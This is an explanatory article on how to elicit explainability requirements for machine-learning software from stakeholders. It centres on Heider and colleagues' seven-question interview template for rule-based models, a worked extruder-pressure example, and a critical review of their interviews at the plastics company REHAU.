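# Asking stakeholders what an AI system must explain: a seven-question interview template and its limits

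## What is an explainability requirement, and why ask people for it?

An explainability requirement is a written statement of what a system must explain, to whom, in what situation and in what respect. The idea comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that finds out and records what a system must do and how well. Developers need such statements most for systems that learn from data, because even the engineers who build such a system can struggle to follow how it produced an output.

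*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) describes a German plant where the company REHAU makes edge bands, the plastic strips that cover the cut edges of furniture boards. An extruder melts plastic granulate and presses it into shape, and the product has the right dimensions only if the pressure is right. The pressure depends on eight adjustable parameters in a highly non-linear way. Software trained on records of past production might tell an operator to slow the extruder's screw. If she has run the line for years and would have left the screw alone, she will want to know why before she changes it.

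The software could display the sensor readings that led to the recommendation, earlier runs in which similar settings worked, the expected error in the prediction, or a formula. All of these might be accurate, but she might find only one useful. Programmers cannot tell which one from their code, so somebody has to ask her or watch her work. Requirements engineers call this elicitation, which means finding out requirements from people, documents and observed work.

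### What counts as an explanation

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, define an explanation by its effect on a particular group of people. A representation of some information explains a thing to a group if any representative member of the group who takes it in comes to understand that thing. In their example, a car's navigation system directs the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because of a traffic message about an accident. An engineer can find the message in the system's log, so the log may well explain the detour to an engineer. The average driver cannot make sense of the log, so it doesn't explain the detour to the driver, though a symbol on the map marking the accident might.

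The definition requires the information to be true, which separates a faithful explanation from a plausible story. It also requires the person to understand, not merely to feel that she does. Bohlender and Köhl also warn against inferring understanding from success, because an engineer who is given the finished fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding what was wrong. Similarly, the extruder operator can slow the screw as told, get good edge bands and know no more about the process than before.

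Where an explanation comes from depends on the kind of model inside the software. A transparent model is one whose structure a person can read directly. Heider and colleagues favour rule-based models, which consist of if-then rules: if the pressure and temperatures lie within certain ranges, then a simple formula predicts the result. Transparency of this sort has limits, since a model with very many rules, or with rules whose conditions are complicated curves, is hard for anyone to follow. For a model that nobody can read directly, such as a large neural network, developers fall back on a post hoc explanation, which they produce afterwards with a separate technique. A chart that estimates how much each sensor reading contributed to a prediction is one example. (Some writers use "post hoc" for timing instead, to mean an explanation that comes after the event.)

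A stakeholder is anyone who uses, supervises, maintains, regulates or is affected by the system. On the factory floor, stakeholders include operators, engineers, managers and safety officers, and can also include customers and regulators. Not all of them want explanations, so *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) uses a separate term, "addressee", for a stakeholder who receives one.

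### A quality of the whole system

Requirements engineers distinguish functional requirements, which state what a system must do (such as "recommend a screw speed"), from non-functional requirements, which state the qualities it must have or the limits it must stay within. Security, reliability and ease of use are non-functional requirements, and most of the literature classes explainability as one too.

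No single component makes the extruder software explainable. The choice of model determines what there is to show, the production records determine whether the software can point to past runs, and the screen determines whether an operator can take any of it in during a shift. Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, add that qualities like explainability are subjective and depend on the person and the context, and that pursuing one can help or hurt another. They are also hard to fix late in a project. A team that has spent a year on a neural network cannot easily make it readable to operators in the last month.

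But calling explainability a quality does not tell a programmer what to build. The quality first has to be translated into functions. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) gives the example of a smart home, where the goal is comfort and the function that serves it is a lamp that dims when the resident is tired. For the operator, the goal is to understand a recommendation, and the function might be a button that shows the reasons. *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2024) goes further and classifies explainability itself as functional. The disagreement seems to matter less than it first appears, because both approaches lead to functions that someone has to specify. The older label, "quality", has the practical advantage of making a team think about explanations before it chooses a model.

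### Two definitions, applied to the operator

People often demand explainability without making clear what they are demanding. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) starts from that complaint, with the long-term aim of a standard procedure for certifying that a system is explainable. Its definition of an explainability requirement gives a certifier something to check, in the form of a set of slots to fill.

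In plain words, the definition calls a system explainable if, in a given context, some means can produce information that makes any representative member of a target group understand a particular aspect of the thing being explained. Because only representative members have to understand, a map that works for drivers in general still qualifies even if one driver cannot read maps. The "means" can be outside the system, such as a second program or a human expert. Bohlender and Köhl count a printed manual as a typical explanation of what a system can do.

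Two years later, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, revised the definition after reviewing 229 papers and holding a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. In their version, a system is explainable with respect to an aspect, relative to an addressee and in a context, if an explainer gives the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect. The explainer, an entity that does the explaining, replaces the abstract "means" of the 2019 version. The revision also moves understanding from the definition of an explanation into the definition of an explainable system. A practical reason they give for requiring understanding is that questionnaires and usability tests can measure it.

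| Slot | Köhl and colleagues | Chazette and colleagues | The operator's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The system | The system | The software that recommends extruder settings |
| Thing explained | A slot of its own | Merged with the aspect | The recommendation to slow the screw |
| Aspect | A slot of its own | An aspect of the system | Which readings led to the recommendation |
| Recipient | Any representative member of a target group | An addressee | An operator on the edge band line, who knows the machine but not machine learning |
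| Context | The context | The context | A running line in mid-shift, with a few minutes to decide |
| Source | A means of producing explanations | An explainer | The software itself, though a process engineer could do it |
| Explanation | Information that makes the recipient understand | Information that enables the addressee to understand | Two sentences naming the readings and their effect on pressure |

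Because the revision merged the thing explained with the aspect, an analyst can fill the single slot with "explain the recommendation" and stop there. But the software could explain the recommendation's purpose, the criteria behind it, the internals of the model that produced it or the accuracy of similar recommendations in the past. All of these are in the list of explainable aspects that Chazette and colleagues drew from the literature. With a separate slot for the aspect, the analyst has to choose. With every slot filled, the operator's requirement might read: when an operator asks, during a running shift, why the software recommends a new setting, the software must name the readings behind the recommendation in words that operators of that line understand.

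Somebody still has to decide whether the finished software meets that requirement. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, propose using a threshold score. In their hospital example, a nurse and a robot compete for the same medical kit, and the nurse wants to know why the robot is likely to get there first, to judge when to give up. The explanation names factors such as each one's speed and starting position and the robot's battery charge. Nurses score a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the software passes if the average exceeds a value they have chosen, say 4. This makes the requirement testable, but the score measures how good the explanations seem to the nurses, which is uncomfortably close to the feeling of understanding that Bohlender and Köhl wanted to distinguish from actual understanding.

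### Why no general answer will do

The evidence suggests that users want different explanations, so one study probably can't fill the slots for everybody. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, based on interviews with 14 machine-learning practitioners at 11 companies, reports that practitioners typically tailor explanations to particular stakeholders, have trouble communicating with non-technical ones, and have no standard industry framework for this work. Heider and colleagues expected some parallels between applications but thought general answers were unlikely to hold for most of them. Their own interviewees wanted a few sentences of text for operators and were content with formulas for data scientists.

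Explaining everything to everyone has drawbacks. Chazette and colleagues catalogued 57 qualities of a system that explainability may affect, and the effects can be good or bad. Explanations can help people learn a system and find its errors. They also take time to read, need extra components that somebody has to maintain, use memory and computing time, and may disclose trade secrets or details that help an attacker. They can distract people in critical situations. Perhaps most worrying for a factory, they can lead users to agree with a wrong suggestion.

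Chazette and Schneider asked ordinary users about both sides. They circulated an online questionnaire in late 2018 through social media and academic mailing lists, and 107 people completed it, 90 in Brazil and 17 in Germany. Participants imagined a navigation app that proposed an unfamiliar route for a trip they had made before. All 107 answered for a smartphone, and 20 who also used a navigation system built into a car answered again for the car. In 91 of the 127 answers (72%), the respondent was interested or extremely interested in an explanation. The figure was 67% for the smartphone and 95% for the car, where a driver has less time to decide. However, 20 people are too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

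Just over half of the points that the researchers identified in participants' suggestions for a good explanation were about why the route had changed. About a third were about the information behind the change, and only 12% were about how the system worked internally. Of the 107 participants, 71 wanted explanations only on request, 30 wanted them only when something exceptional happened, and two never wanted any.

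The questionnaire then asked for three advantages and three disadvantages. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, so the percentages are shares of statements, not of people. The most common advantage was better understanding of the system (20%), followed by a better experience of using it (13%). Others included easier use (11%) and trust (7%). The disadvantages included unnecessary information (27%), annoyance or tedium (20%), interference with the use of the system (16%), explanations that make things harder to understand (14%) and lost time (9%). Chazette and Schneider call this a double-edged sword because the same feature can improve a system's usability or damage it, depending on the design.

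The participants were comfortable with technology and were asked about an imaginary situation involving everyday software, so the percentages are weak evidence about extruder operators. The form asked for disadvantages, so it was bound to collect some, and it can't show how much they matter. The list of possible harms is more useful to a plant manager because it gives interviewers specific drawbacks to ask about. Interviewers need these because people tend to say yes to explanations when they don't see the drawbacks. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) call this the "why-not mentality" in *From Quality Properties to Practice*.

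### What an interview has to establish

Asking stakeholders remains the practical starting point. Researchers have tried to detect the need for an explanation from biometric signals, but Obaidi and colleagues report that these signals do not yet predict it reliably. Asking also helps developers write adequate requirements. The *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines a requirement's adequacy as the degree to which it expresses the stakeholders' true and agreed desires and needs. A developer who guesses at the operator's needs may write a clear, testable requirement that is still inadequate.

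In a structured interview, every participant gets the same questions in the same order, which makes the answers easy to compare. A semi-structured interview also starts from prepared questions, but the interviewer can depart from them to follow up an unexpected remark or clear up a misunderstanding. Heider and colleagues wrote a seven-question template for semi-structured interviews, aimed at rule-based models.

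Whatever the format, the interviewer has to establish the content of the explanation, meaning which outputs or events need one and what about them needs explaining. With the operator, this means learning whether she doubts the recommendation itself, the sensor behind it, or the software's record on her machine. The interviewer also has to identify the audience, what they already know, and the conditions under which they will read the explanation. "Operators" may be too broad a group if a newcomer and someone with twenty years' experience need different things.

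The last part of an explainability requirement is the level of detail, which here includes vocabulary. An explanation may cover one recommendation or the behaviour of the whole model, and it may use everyday words or formulas. The international technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists the audience's expertise and the information's scope, completeness and depth as separate properties of an explanation need. These properties do vary independently in practice. For example, an operator and a data scientist may both ask which readings led to a recommendation, but an answer that satisfies one will be of little use to the other.

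## What do the seven questions ask, and what does each answer decide?

Heider and colleagues wrote their template for teams considering a learning classifier system. These systems are a family of machine-learning methods, dating from the 1970s, that produce rule-based models. ("Classifier" is the family's old word for a rule, and many of these systems predict numbers instead of classes.) Four of the seven questions are about the parts of such a model and make little sense to someone who has never seen one.

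### How the rules produce a prediction

The "if" part of a rule is its condition and the "then" part is its conclusion. The conclusion is a small model, often a linear formula, that the training software fits only to the past cases that meet the condition. The system also records each rule's quality, such as the number of past cases the rule covers and its error on them.

Rules can overlap. Heider (2025), in *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*, contrasts them with decision trees, which divide the possible situations into regions that never overlap, so exactly one prediction applies to any case. Overlap can make predictions change more smoothly from one region to the next, but the system then needs a way to combine the rules that match. Specialists call this mixing and usually do it with a weighted average.

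A toy version of the extruder model shows the arithmetic. It uses three rules and invented numbers to predict pressure from two inputs, screw speed and temperature, instead of eight adjustable parameters.

| Rule | Speed (rpm) | Temperature (°C) | Predicted pressure (bar) | Past runs covered | Error score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 50 | 180 to 205 | 200 + 2 × speed − 0.8 × temperature | 80 | 4 | 20 |
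| B | 40 to 80 | 190 to 210 | 207 + 3 × speed − 1 × temperature | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 20 to 80 | 205 to 230 | 150 + 2 × speed − 0.6 × temperature | 30 | 6 | 5 |

The weights follow the scheme in SupRB, a learning classifier system that Heider's group designed to produce small, readable models. SupRB weights each rule by the number of past cases it covers divided by its error, so a rule counts for more when it covers more cases and fits them better. XCS, the best-known learning classifier system, instead weights each rule by its "fitness", which *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) describes as an estimate of accuracy relative to the rule's niche. A developer explaining why one rule outweighs another in XCS therefore has to look at the neighbouring rules too.

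Suppose the line is running at 45 rpm and 200 °C. Rules A and B match, and rule C does not, because its range starts at 205 °C. Rule A predicts 200 + 90 − 160 = 130 bar. Rule B predicts 207 + 135 − 200 = 142 bar. The weighted average is (20 × 130 + 10 × 142) / (20 + 10) = 134 bar.

If the product needs 127 bar, the software can try other speeds until it predicts that pressure. At 42 rpm, rule A gives 124 bar, rule B gives 133, and the average is 127. So the software recommends slowing the screw from 45 to 42 rpm, and the operator wants to know why.

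### The wording and purpose of the questions

Heider and colleagues first published the questions in 2021 as open research questions that they hoped to answer in the coming years, not as interview questions. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) give the fullest version in *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI*. The table keeps their wording but shortens Q5.

| | Question | What the answer helps to decide |
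|---|---|---|
| Q1 | To what extent does a stakeholder request explanations? | Whether the model has to be readable, and what the screen shows |
| Q2 | What are the differences within a type of stakeholder? | Whether one explanation per role is enough |
| Q3 | How many rules may the served model contain before being considered too large? | A cap on rules |
| Q4 | What form can conditions take before they are too complex to be understood? | Simple ranges or curved boundaries |
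| Q5 | How much does it matter why a rule's boundary lies where it does? | Whether the training method itself needs explaining |
| Q6 | What form can conclusions take before they are too complex to be understood? | Linear formulas or something more complex |
| Q7 | What information do stakeholders request about the training process? | What the team records and discloses about data and responsibilities |

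Q1, Q2 and Q7 are general, and a team could put them to the future users of any machine-learning model. Q3 to Q6 presuppose rules, though they would also suit a decision tree. ("The served model" in Q3 means the finished model that people actually use.)

Ideally, the answers are detailed enough for a team to derive exact requirements for the model and choose a training method that can meet them. Heider and colleagues also think stakeholders will learn from the questions what they can expect from such a model. Later, the team can use the answers to justify a limitation or a trade-off without explaining the algorithm.

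### Q1 and Q2: how much explanation, and for whom

Q1 covers how deep, frequent and varied explanations should be. A machine operator may prefer examples from past production while a quality inspector prefers charts, or the other way round. Some people may want more explanation than regulations require, and others may want none. Q1 also covers how much people value explanations if providing them makes the predictions worse.

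An operator might answer that she wants a sentence or two, only when she asks, and an earlier run to compare with. The toy model can supply this with a sentence saying that slowing the screw to 42 rpm should lower the pressure from 134 to 127 bar, and a link to one of the 80 past runs behind rule A. Heider imagines a message that names a colleague who met a similar situation and gives the date, the settings and the quality of the product. This is easy with rules because each condition can be traced to the past cases it covers. In a neural network, every training case usually influences every weight, so there is no short list of cases to show.

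Q1 can change the decision to use rules at all, but none of this changes the three rules. If stakeholders do not care about explanations, Heider and colleagues are content for the team to use deep learning instead. If stakeholders do care but would not give up any accuracy, the team has to find out whether a readable model can be as accurate as deep learning.

In the later versions, Q2 asks about differences between stakeholders of the same type, such as two operators. One operator might say that newcomers will open every explanation, whereas she will look only when a number surprises her. In the 2021 version, Q2 asked about differences between types, such as operators and managers, which the later versions cover under Q1.

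An answer like this suggests a short text with further detail behind a button. The newcomer might read that a faster screw raises the pressure. The experienced operator could open the ranges of rules A and B and check whether they fit what she knows about the line. Larger differences between users might justify personal settings, or even separate models for different people, though each extra model would need to be maintained.

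### Q3 to Q6: the rules themselves

Q3 asks for a number, but a rule-based model has two sizes that matter, the total number of rules and the number used in a single prediction. In the toy model, these are three and two. An operator deciding whether to slow the screw doesn't need rule C, but a process engineer who wants to know how temperature affects pressure across the whole range has to read all three rules.

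Suppose stakeholders want no more than twenty rules in total and no more than three per prediction. The team can enforce the total by penalising large rule sets during training or by deleting redundant rules afterwards. To enforce the limit per prediction, it can mix only the three matching rules with the best quality. This second limit can also change the prediction and the recommendation. In the toy model, with a limit of one, rule A alone would predict 130 bar at the current settings instead of 134, and the software would recommend 43.5 rpm instead of 42.

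Heider and colleagues advise building this kind of limit into training, because the best place for a rule may depend on how many others the system can mix with it. In *How to Design an LCS to Create Explainable AI Models*, Heider (2025) reports that limiting the number of mixed rules during training still reduced predictive power by a statistically significant amount, though the loss was often acceptable in practice.

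*Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) compared SupRB with XCSF, a version of XCS that predicts numbers, on four public datasets. SupRB's models averaged between about 3 and 26 rules, depending on the dataset, and XCSF's averaged between about 560 and 2,250. XCSF was more accurate on two datasets and SupRB on one, and the fourth showed no significant difference. XCSF probably needed fewer rules than it used to reach its accuracy, since it kept filling its rule set to the permitted maximum long after its error had stopped changing much. Small differences in the answer to Q3 can still matter, because a cap of 20 rules would have excluded the average SupRB model on two of the four datasets.

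Q4 is about the shape of conditions. If each input has a simple range, a condition on speed and temperature forms a rectangle on a chart, and a condition on more than two inputs forms a "hyperrectangle". Developers can also use ellipses, small program trees called code fragments, or neural networks, and some of these give better predictions.

In the toy model, the largest ellipse that fits inside rule A's rectangle would exclude the point at 48 rpm and 203 °C, even though both readings lie within rule A's ranges. At that temperature, the ellipse allows only speeds between about 27 and 43 rpm. An operator can check speed and temperature separately against ranges, but with an ellipse the permitted speed depends on the temperature, and with eight inputs it would depend on the other seven. Heider's group left ellipses out of its comparison with XCSF for this reason, judging them less interpretable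 for the average user despite their better performance.

An operator might reply that she wants to see the range for each reading, in which case the team would use rectangles. She might also reply that she doesn't need to see the condition as long as somebody has made sure that the rule applies. The team would then be freer to use complicated shapes, but it would lose the clear boundaries that allow counterfactual explanations, which describe what would happen if the situation were slightly different. At 50 rpm and 200 °C, the toy model predicts about 146 bar. Just above 50 rpm, rule A stops applying, only rule B applies, and the prediction jumps to about 157 bar. An operator who is about to speed up the screw may well want to know about that boundary.

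Q5 asks how much people care why the edge is at 50 rpm. Training determines where the edge falls. Most learning classifier systems are trained with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random variants of a solution and keeps the better ones. SupRB starts a new rule around a past case, favouring cases that the current model predicts badly. In the 2022 experiments, it then made 20 random variants of the rule with wider ranges, took the best as the next starting point, and repeated this until the scores stopped improving. The score rewards low error and wide coverage. A second search then picks a small set of rules from the resulting pool.

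Suppose the plant's past runs span 20 to 80 rpm and 180 to 230 °C. Rule A covers half of each span, or a quarter of the rectangle they form. Raising its upper speed limit from 50 to 56 rpm would increase this to 30%, but it might also bring in runs that the rule's formula predicts badly. The limit is 50 rpm because the search did not find one with a better score. Most operators would probably accept this explanation, in which case the team can choose any training method that produces the right kind of model. If they insist on a fuller explanation, the team will have trouble giving one, because Heider and colleagues regard explaining how evolutionary algorithms behave as a challenging open issue.

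Q6 asks about conclusions what Q4 asks about conditions. Heider's dissertation replaces "conclusions" with "local models", which is more precise but hardly easier for an operator to understand. Rule A's conclusion is linear, so each extra rpm adds 2 bar and each extra degree subtracts 0.8 bar anywhere within the rule's ranges. A small neural network in its place might predict better, but the effect of one rpm would vary from point to point. The team would have to estimate which inputs matter most and show that estimate instead of the formula.

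Linear formulas have their own difficulties. Where rules A and B overlap, mixing them means that one extra rpm adds about 2.3 bar, a figure that appears in neither rule. Q6 therefore also covers whether people can follow how rules combine. Real rules are also longer. Heider's group printed one that SupRB learned for predicting the strength of concrete. It has eight ranges and eight coefficients, covers 84 training cases and belongs to a model of 23 rules. The researchers could see from it that, within those ranges, more cement, more slag and greater age make the concrete stronger, while more water and superplasticizer make it weaker. Being able to read this from the rule is an advantage over a black box, but it takes some patience.

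An operator might say she wants to know only the two or three readings that matter most. The team could then keep linear conclusions and add regularisation, a penalty during training that holds coefficients down, to look for formulas with only a few large ones. The explanation could name those few inputs without leaving out much.

### Q7: where the model came from

Q7 concerns the circumstances of training, including who gathered, cleaned and selected the data, which departments were involved, and which data the team left out. An operator might ask whether the data include runs from her own line. All 80 runs behind rule A could come from a different extruder, or from the months before the plant changed its granulate, and nobody could tell by reading the rule.

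The team uses the answers to decide what to write down while it builds the model and what to make available afterwards. The answers could also lead the team to retrain the model, but they don't determine the form of the rules. If operators know that a temperature sensor was faulty last spring, the team will want to hear about it before fitting a formula to the readings.

### Weaknesses in the design

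The most serious problem is that Q3, Q4 and Q6 ask people to predict their own comprehension. Somebody who has never worked with a rule-based model can only guess how many rules would be too many. Heider and colleagues knew that most participants would be unfamiliar with such models, so they showed them a simple example and a rule with eight inputs before asking Q3. This gives people the vocabulary but prepares them poorly for judging a set of thirty rules. People may also feel that they understand overlapping ranges until they have to work out a prediction from them. A team would learn more by giving people rule sets of different sizes and watching what they can do with them.

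SupRB has to balance error against the number of rules, and a firm limit on either would help the search. But according to Heider's dissertation, stakeholders are unlikely to be able to state such limits definitively enough, even for a specific situation. If so, an answer of "twenty" is better read as "fairly small" than as a threshold for the software to enforce.

Counting rules is also an inconsistent way to measure length, because each rule grows with the number of inputs. The toy model's three rules contain six ranges and six coefficients, while three rules for a machine with eight inputs would contain 24 of each. Two people who both answer "twenty rules" may have very different amounts of reading in mind, depending on which example they have just seen.

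Q1 has a different fault. It bundles several questions together. A process engineer may want deep explanations occasionally, while an operator may want shallow ones often, yet both could truthfully answer "to a large extent". The trade-off between explainability and accuracy should have its own question, preferably with figures. An engineer can think about a question like "Would you accept a readable model if its predictions were off by 5 bar instead of 4?" Asking how important explainability is if predictions might suffer encourages people to express an attitude instead.

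Finally, none of the seven questions covers the decision the explanation is meant to serve. The same prediction calls for different explanations depending on what the person is about to do. If the operator is deciding whether to slow the screw, she may need the record of rules A and B in similar runs. If she suspects the temperature sensor, it would be more useful to know that a reading 5 degrees too high makes the predicted pressure about 4 bar too low. Someone could answer all seven questions without mentioning the sensor. Under the previous section's definitions, the template identifies the recipient and the level of detail fairly well, but is weak on the aspect to explain and the context.

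Heider and colleagues partly address these problems by presenting the questions as a template for other people's studies and inviting practitioners to add questions and to adjust or elaborate the existing ones. A team can easily add a question about decisions and split Q1 into parts. This flexibility helps less with Q3, Q4 and Q6, because people will still have to guess at the answers, however the questions are worded, unless they have something to try out.

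Their other reply is that the answers may show that rules are the wrong choice. A team whose stakeholders want a single formula could use a linear model, which amounts to one rule that applies everywhere. If the stakeholders want exactly one rule to apply at a time, the team could use a decision tree. This sensible safeguard makes the template less biased toward learning classifier systems than it might seem. But stakeholders who have seen examples only of rules are unlikely to say they would prefer a different kind of model. The interviewer would have to show them examples of the alternatives too.

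## What did the interviews at a plastics company establish?

Heider and colleagues tried the seven questions at REHAU, first in a pilot session with a director and some of his staff, then in four individual interviews. The software's design was still open, so the answers could change it.

### The assistant that REHAU planned

REHAU's operators make many routine adjustments by hand, and the researchers describe their workload as substantial. The company wanted an assistance system that would take over some of this work, help operators deal with disturbances, and save material and energy. Part of the system already existed as a web-based troubleshooting tool. An operator clicks from a broad area down to a specific defect and gets a list of common solutions, with an estimate of how successful each has been. The operator reports whether the suggestion helped, and good feedback promotes it for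 the next person with the same problem.

The missing component would learn from production records, and the edge band extruder was the example application. The extruder has eight adjustable parameters and many sensors, most of which measure temperature in its different sections. The software would predict pressure, because measuring the product's size and shape directly would require complicated laser scans.

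Developers could also combine the two parts. A path through the troubleshooting tool is already a kind of if-then rule, so they could add it to the learned model to cover situations with few past runs. Heider and colleagues expect operators to find such rules more reliable than learned ones because these rules come from other operators.

The researchers distinguished four levels of autonomy. REHAU could move up them as the software matured and people came to trust it:

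1. The operator chooses the settings, and the software predicts the quality of the product.
2. The software suggests possible settings and predicts the quality for each.
3. The software picks one set of settings and asks the operator to confirm it.
4. The software regulates the machine by itself, and the operator supervises.

An operator probably needs different explanations at different levels. At level 1, she would want to know why her settings might turn out badly. At level 4, she hasn't chosen anything and may ask for an explanation only after something has gone wrong. The higher levels would probably come sooner on less critical parts of a line and on machines with good data. A machine that had analogue controls until recently may lack important sensors, or may not have been online long enough for its data to show how the seasons affect it.

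### The pilot and the four interviews

The researchers already leaned towards learning classifier systems before the interviews, because managers and development staff had raised transparency in earlier talks. They wanted to check whether explainability mattered as much as they assumed and, if so, what the system's rules should look like. They also wanted to win acceptance by giving people a stake in the assistant early, so that no one would feel an ill-suited system had been forced on them. Seeking acceptance is a good reason to hold interviews, but it makes them a less neutral test of whether people want the assistant.

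The pilot interview was with the director of Smart Factory, the department responsible for machine automation, data science, sensors and assistance systems. He knew the plans well but found the structure of a rule-based model unclear, so the researchers improvised a visual aid, which they kept for the later interviews. He thought Q6, about the form of conclusions, was impossible to answer without knowing the model's task and performance, and he could say little with confidence about Q7, which concerned training. The researchers then expanded their introduction, translated the questions into German and wrote follow-up questions based on some of his answers.

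The main interviews took about 45 minutes each. Interviewees first described their job and their history at REHAU. The researchers then introduced the topic, the levels of autonomy and the extruder example, and went through the questions on slides so that interviewees could reread them. They kept jargon to a minimum and encouraged interviewees to ask for clarification. Before Q3, interviewees saw the example rules from the previous section. Seven questions about five roles make 35 possible answers, which is a lot to cover in 45 minutes, and the published results have gaps.

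| Interviewee | Job at the time | Background |
|---|---|---|
| A | Process engineer and supervisor in edge band production | Former operator and team leader |
| B | Head of recycling and plant optimisation in the window branch | Former operator, then process engineer, with promotions up to plant management |
| C | Head of the data lab | Statistician by background, with years of contact with operators at the machines |
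| D | Member of the data lab who keeps its systems running | Formerly in research and development, then IT |

None of the four was a current operator. Everything the study reports about operators comes from two former operators, two people who work with operators, and the director. The researchers asked interviewees to answer as operators separately from their other roles. They also warn that people's job history affects their answers, and that companies often have too few people in each role for such biases to average out.

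Both former operators had moved into senior jobs, so they may have been unusually interested in how the process works. A still dealt with operators every day, which helps, but neither had ever run a line with software like this. In the dissertation, Heider calls the respondents "a large and diverse set of stakeholders". They were diverse, but there were only four of them, plus the director's group. (A later section deals with whom a team should ask.)

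### What each role wants, according to the interviewees

| Role | Explanations | Limits on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Two or three sentences on request, perhaps with pictures; no graphs or formulas | At most about four matching rules, with three or four dominant inputs; any number of rules in total |
| Team leader | Text and graphs | As for operators, with simple ranges as conditions |
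| Production manager | Dashboards and graphs about production | None stated |
| Process engineer | Varied, in-depth tools for the whole model and for decisions that went wrong | 15 to 20 rules in total for extrusion |
| Data scientist | In-depth explanations, which may include formulas | 30 to 100 rules indicate a highly complex model |

These numbers come from very few people. Only A set the limit at four matching rules, though all four interviewees agreed that only a few should match. A and D both gave the figures of three or four dominant inputs and 15 to 20 rules, and A added that the right size depends on the problem. C and D mentioned 30 to 100 rules only when probed further. They meant that a model of that size would be hard to analyse, so a developer shouldn't treat 100 as an acceptable maximum.

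Text was the most widely supported form of explanation for operators. A and B wanted a few sentences and thought graphs and dashboards useless for this role, and all four ruled out formulas. B suggested offering explanations only on request. A and D thought pictures of the defects that poor settings can cause, or other information about past production, might help. B thought a probability of success would be useful but not essential, as long as the model's output was more than a guess.

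Heider and colleagues identify two uses for these short texts. An operator can check a recommendation against her own understanding of the machine or learn something she didn't know. Learning from the texts matters most to newcomers, who would otherwise have to interrupt a colleague or supervisor.

Process engineers also wanted to study the model to improve the process itself, for example by changing the hardware, the mix of materials or the switching of hydraulic valves. According to the researchers, nobody had mentioned this use in earlier discussions. It explains why the total number of rules matters to the engineers. This may be the study's most valuable result, because a team that had asked only about operators would have had no reason to limit the size of the whole model.

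On Q5, everyone agreed that nobody running the machine needed to know why a rule's boundary lies where it does. C and D thought it might interest a data scientist, but only professionally.

### Where the answers conflicted

The director had expected that only data scientists might want to read the whole model. He accepted a large number of rules, as long as somebody verified the model with well-chosen test data. But A said that process engineers would often analyse the full model. The two people from the data lab cared more about the rules that match a given situation than about the total number of rules, and C thought that intensive checks on some of the rules would let data scientists trust the rest. The researchers had no upper limit on the number of rules after the pilot, but they had a limit of 20 after the main interviews.

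The director and the interviewees also disagreed about how experience affects the need for explanations. He thought experienced operators would probably ignore the software and so never ask for explanations. All four interviewees agreed that experience makes some predictions obvious, but A, B and C said very experienced people might want more depth, either to be convinced or to see how the model had found something they had missed. A and B thought attitude and motivation mattered more than experience. If they are right, a team should not use years of service to decide who gets which explanation.

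A objected that personal settings might suit individual operators but would make the software harder to use for the team leaders and process engineers whom operators call for help.

A and B disagreed about how curious operators are. A thought operators would trust the software more if they knew which lines and products the data came from, who selected the inputs and who built the model. B thought they would accept suggestions without asking for any of this, as long as the predictions were correct. B also expected team leaders to lose interest in explanations while production ran on schedule.

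Heider and colleagues report these differences partly as differences between plants. They conclude that operators in edge band production want explanations much more often than operators in window production, who would probably ask only when something goes wrong. They concede that this difference might come from the interviewees themselves, but find it very plausible that it comes from the work, since one window operator may run several lines at once. They may well be right, but A was the only interviewee from the edge band plant and B the only one from a window plant, so the interviews can't separate a difference between plants from a difference between two people.

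The interviews also left the trade-off between transparency and accuracy vague. Interviewee A thought operators would choose a transparent model over a better-performing one if the two were practically equivalent, in a generous sense of "equivalent". C and D would replace a substantially worse transparent model with a less readable one that had passed rigorous statistical tests. These views are compatible in general terms but could conflict over whether a specific extra error, such as 1 bar, is substantial. The published answers don't give a figure for this.

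Most of the answers also don't refer to a particular level of autonomy. The director expected that as the software took over more decisions, operators would ask for fewer explanations and process engineers would need more. D thought conditions would matter more to data scientists as automation increased. It is less clear whether "two or three sentences on request" was meant for software that makes suggestions or for software that runs the machine.

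### The design that followed

Heider and colleagues drew the following consequences for the model:

- Conditions should be simple ranges, and conclusions should be linear formulas.
- Each formula should have only about three large coefficients, so that people can see which inputs matter.
- The model should have few rules in total, and only a few should take part in any one prediction.
- Developers can choose the training algorithm freely, because nobody asked for an explanation of it.

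On several points the design follows the needs of the most demanding reader. A and B said operators did not need to see conditions, and C would have accepted complicated ones that had been analyzed separately. The design uses simple ranges mainly for the engineers and team leaders who would have to work with the rules. This is reasonable when everyone shares one model, but it gave a single process engineer a large influence on the result.

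The researchers' suggestion for getting a few large coefficients is less convincing. They propose regularisation and give the Tikhonov method (ridge regression) as an example. It penalises the squares of the coefficients, which tends to shrink all of them without singling out three. A lasso penalty, which uses absolute values and can reduce some coefficients to exactly zero, would be closer to what the interviewees wanted.

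The researchers give three as an example of a limit on rules per prediction, although A had said up to four. Heider later reported in the dissertation that stakeholders had preferred "3 rules or less". This shows how one person's rough estimate can become a firmer and slightly different requirement as it passes from document to document.

### Can SupRB stay within these limits?

No finished REHAU assistant is available to test, but the group's own rule learner, SupRB, gives some idea of whether such a model is feasible. In *SupRB*, Heider, Pätzel and Hähner (2020) had proposed a system of that name for setting industrial machinery before the interviews. They argued that operators would need understandable reasons before they trusted its recommendations. That version used ranges as conditions, and its formulas included squares and products of the inputs.

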